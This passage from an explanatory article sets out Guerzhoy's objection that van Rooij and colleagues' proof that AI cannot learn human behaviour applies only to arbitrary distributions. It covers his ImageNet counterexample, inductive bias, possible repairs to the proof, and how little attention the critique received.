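The objection concerns D, which van Rooij and colleagues introduce in the main text as the distribution of what people do in different situations. But in the appendix, they require the learning method M to succeed whatever the distribution is.

The proof depends on the stronger requirement because M receives data from Perfect-vs-Chance, the artificial problem about labelled strings of bits. A method that is good at learning human behaviour could easily fail on such strings. It might return a useless program even when a perfect one exists, and the procedure would then wrongly answer that there is no perfect program. Such a procedure doesn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so it doesn't contradict Hirahara's result, and M could exist.

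Guerzhoy writes that if D can be any distribution, the proof can hold, but "AI-by-Learning" is then a misleading name for the general problem of learning a function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions can't be learned efficiently. If D is human behaviour, the name fits, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that a method for learning it would solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

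This also weakens their claim that Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than the one real engineers face. Her perfect data and low bar for success make it easier, but she needs a method that can learn from any data, while real engineers only need one that can learn from people.

A hard problem often has easy special cases. Satisfiability, for example, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. The general problem is NP-hard. If the formula is a list of conditions with at most two variables each, such as "Ann comes or Bob stays at home", a computer can solve it quickly even when the list is very long. With three variables per condition, the problem is NP-hard again. So a special case of a hard problem may be easy, or it may still be hard. Guerzhoy points out that human behaviour is highly structured. Human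 chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. This shows that human behaviour is a special case, but it doesn't show that the case is easy.

### The ImageNet test case

To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to a task that computers can already do, classifying the photographs in ImageNet. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people have labelled with what they show. The version researchers usually use has 1,000 categories, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time.

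Suppose the situations in the formal problem are photographs, the behaviours are labels, and D gives the probability of each photograph and label occurring together. Suppose also that some fast method learns to label photographs slightly better than chance. One could then give it the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were photographs, test the programs it returns, and keep the best one. By the reasoning of the Ingenia Theorem, this would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara ruled out. It would follow that no fast method can learn to label ImageNet photographs even slightly better than chance.

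That conclusion is false. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton reported in 2012 that they had trained a neural network to do this well. Van Rooij and colleagues cite that work as an example of how large AI models can be.

They could answer that ImageNet is too simple to count, since they allow that engineers may solve the learning problem for trivially simple situations. But an uncompressed colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 1.6 million bits, so n is not small. They could also say that only a few of those bits matter for naming the object, because they define n as the length of the *relevant* information. In that case, though, the difficulty depends on how the data are structured, which Guerzhoy says the proof leaves out.

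Another possible answer is that a program can label photographs without seeing as people do. Van Rooij and colleagues cite research on how neural networks differ from human vision, and may well be right that the two differ. But the ImageNet labels came from people, and the theorem is supposed to rule out even a program that does slightly better than chance.

### Inductive bias

Any set of examples fits endlessly many rules. Most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 expect 10, although a rule that continues with 37 fits the same four numbers. A learning method also has to favour some rules over others, a preference called its inductive bias. According to the No Free Lunch theorems, no method is better than the rest on arbitrary problems. A method works well on one kind of data because its bias suits that kind.

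Guerzhoy gives the example of the convolutional neural network, the type that Krizhevsky and his co-authors used. It searches for the same small patterns in every part of an image, so what it learns about an edge in one corner helps it recognise edges everywhere else. This suits photographs, but the network would lose most of its advantage if somebody shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, even though the images would contain as much information as before.

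Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, so she could choose one whose bias suits human behaviour. The proof removes this advantage because it requires the same method to succeed on data unrelated to people.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know which bias would produce AGI, and he accepts that people may never find one. But he says that, as far as he knows, nobody has proved that finding one is mathematically impossible. Following the philosopher David Hume, he adds that whether learning from experience works depends on what the universe happens to be like. Anyone who argues that it can't work for a particular subject therefore needs evidence about the world as well as mathematics.

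Other theorists try to explain the success of machine learning. Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* uses complexity theory to study why trained models can represent complex systems so well. Part of his answer is that they work with probabilities. For example, a weather model can give a 30% chance of rain without calculating the movement of every air molecule.

### Could the authors repair the proof?

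Van Rooij and colleagues couldn't just declare that D stands for human behaviour and leave the rest of the proof unchanged, because NP-hardness is a property of an infinite family of cases. Any single case can be solved quickly by a program that already contains the right answer, even if nobody knows what that program is. The authors would therefore have to define a family of distributions that are all recognisably human, and then prove that it contains hard cases. Guerzhoy thinks the lack of a precise definition of "human-like" is one of the main obstacles.

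Van Rooij and colleagues write in the paper that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. If so, human behaviour includes the results of every possible algorithm, and some of those must be very hard to learn from examples.

Guerzhoy anticipates this move and doubts that it would work. People have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps when they do a long calculation. The calculation may be much easier to learn from data that include those steps, and the task may become unnatural if they are left out. His example is the one-time pad, a method of encryption that combines a message with a random secret key of the same length. A person can do this by hand, and nobody who lacks the key can predict the result. But if a program also failed to predict it, we would learn nothing interesting about whether the program resembles a person. Guerzhoy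 also suspects that most of the algorithms people actually carry out are already known, and that code for them exists and could be part of the training data.

The low bar for success makes the proof even harder to repair. In the earlier example with 1,024 possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 0.78% of the time and Dr. Ingenia needs 0.79%. If her program handled one situation in a hundred perfectly and guessed in the rest, it would succeed about 1.77% of the time. To show that her task is intractable for human data, the authors would have to show that practically all human behaviour is hard to learn, including greetings and small talk, and not just a few hard algorithms.

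Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machine learning can produce AGI, and he takes no position on whether somebody could repair the paper's proof.

Guerzhoy makes a bolder argument about the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP in a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). He points out that physical processes on Earth produced creatures with language. If producing such creatures is an intractable problem, he reasons, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP, a doubt he calls only "somewhat uncommon" among specialists.

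The argument from evolution is much less convincing than the objection about D. Evolution didn't have to match samples of the behaviour of a species that already existed, so it never faced Dr. Ingenia's problem. Its success on one planet is also weak evidence of how a problem's difficulty grows with size. A simpler possibility than P = NP is that producing creatures with language was never intractable.

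### The authors' side

Van Rooij and her co-authors don't appear to have published a reply to either the 2024 version of Guerzhoy's criticism or the journal article. In her August 2023 thread on X, van Rooij answered engineers who doubted the proof, but that was more than a year before Guerzhoy raised his objection.

Some passages in the 2024 paper look like replies to his criticism, but they assume that the theorem holds. One is the argument that engineers couldn't get around the theorem by building a mind in pieces, and another is the explanation of why AI systems only seem human-like. Both fail if the proof doesn't apply to human behaviour.

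In their 2026 article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest list several points to keep readers from mistaking AI systems for theories of the mind. One is that "tasks are not capacities". This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that a program that labels photographs has human vision, but it doesn't answer Guerzhoy, who uses ImageNet only to test the logic of the proof. Another point is that AI systems "cannot scale", which is the disputed claim that the theorem was supposed to establish.

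### What tests of AI systems can show

The paper predicts that AI systems, when tested "rigorously and unbiasedly", will turn out to behave qualitatively differently from people. Researchers can check this prediction without any mathematics.

Van Rooij and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in support. Adolfi and two other researchers compared neural networks with people at recognising speech, and their article's title mentions "successes and critical failures". The other study concerns how AI systems handle less common features of language. Failures of this kind fit the theorem, but they would be unsurprising without it, since a system may be unlike people simply because its engineers had limited data or built it for another purpose.

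The prediction is also hard to refute. The authors write that anyone who thinks their AI is very human-like is "not testing it critically enough", so the authors could attribute any success to a lenient test.

Kolokolova and her co-authors make a riskier claim when they write that existing systems don't even meet the theorem's low standard of doing slightly better than chance. The formal problem counts an answer as a success if a person might give it, and a correct answer to an easy question usually qualifies. A system that answers many such questions correctly therefore beats chance on them. But a set of questions covers only a tiny part of what people do. People also comfort friends, change their minds and get bored, and a model could answer every question correctly without doing any of these things in a human way.

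The authors also say that AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", but a system can be wrong that often and still perform very well. There are about 10³⁰ situations that take 100 bits to describe. A program that was right in 99% of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁸.

The theorem itself is a mathematical statement about how the difficulty of learning grows, so no test result could refute it. Succeeding at a task is also different from imitating people. If most people get a puzzle wrong in the same way, a program that solves it may be less human-like than one that makes the common mistake.

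Success at tasks counts against the headlines, because the headlines were about ability. Each task at which a machine matches or beats people makes it harder to believe that AI will never be smarter than they are, even if the machine works very differently from a person. Such successes don't show that human-level AI is coming, but without a proof that applies to people, the "never" and "ever" in the headlines have no mathematical support.

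### How far the criticism travelled

The Dutch and English news items appeared at the end of September 2024, before Guerzhoy posted his critique, so they couldn't have mentioned it. Thaller told the Humanist discussion group in early November, about a week before the critique, that he could find no fault in the proof. His verdict is compatible with Guerzhoy's, since the proof does work for the formal problem and the dispute is over whether that problem describes learning from people.

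Guerzhoy promoted his objection in blog and Reddit posts, and then in the 2026 paper, written for a workshop on philosophy and machine learning at a major conference in Seoul. There he sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit involved. Some sceptics say that no computer could produce human-level language, others that the computation would take too long, and others that the models couldn't learn it from a realistic amount of data. He puts the paper by van Rooij and colleagues in the last group and calls it a "paradigmatic example". He also credits the authors with stating their argument formally, because this made it possible to find the flaw.

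Specialists might come across the criticism in these places, but few readers of ScienceBlog or Computable would. No newspaper or broadcaster appears to have reported it, and neither Radboud nor the sites that ran its release seem to have issued a correction. Even the original paper has had a modest academic readership. The University of Bristol's page for the article by van Rooij and colleagues shows 24 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, while the Hacker News thread about the press release has more than ten times as many comments.

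The 2024 press release would also be awkward to correct, because its readers would not understand a note about the distribution D unless the press office first explained the mathematics it had left out.

Radboud University could have done this in June 2026, when it publicised van Rooij and Guest's article for psychologists. By then Guerzhoy's critique had been public for about nineteen months. In her statement, van Rooij again relied on the earlier research without mentioning that it was disputed.
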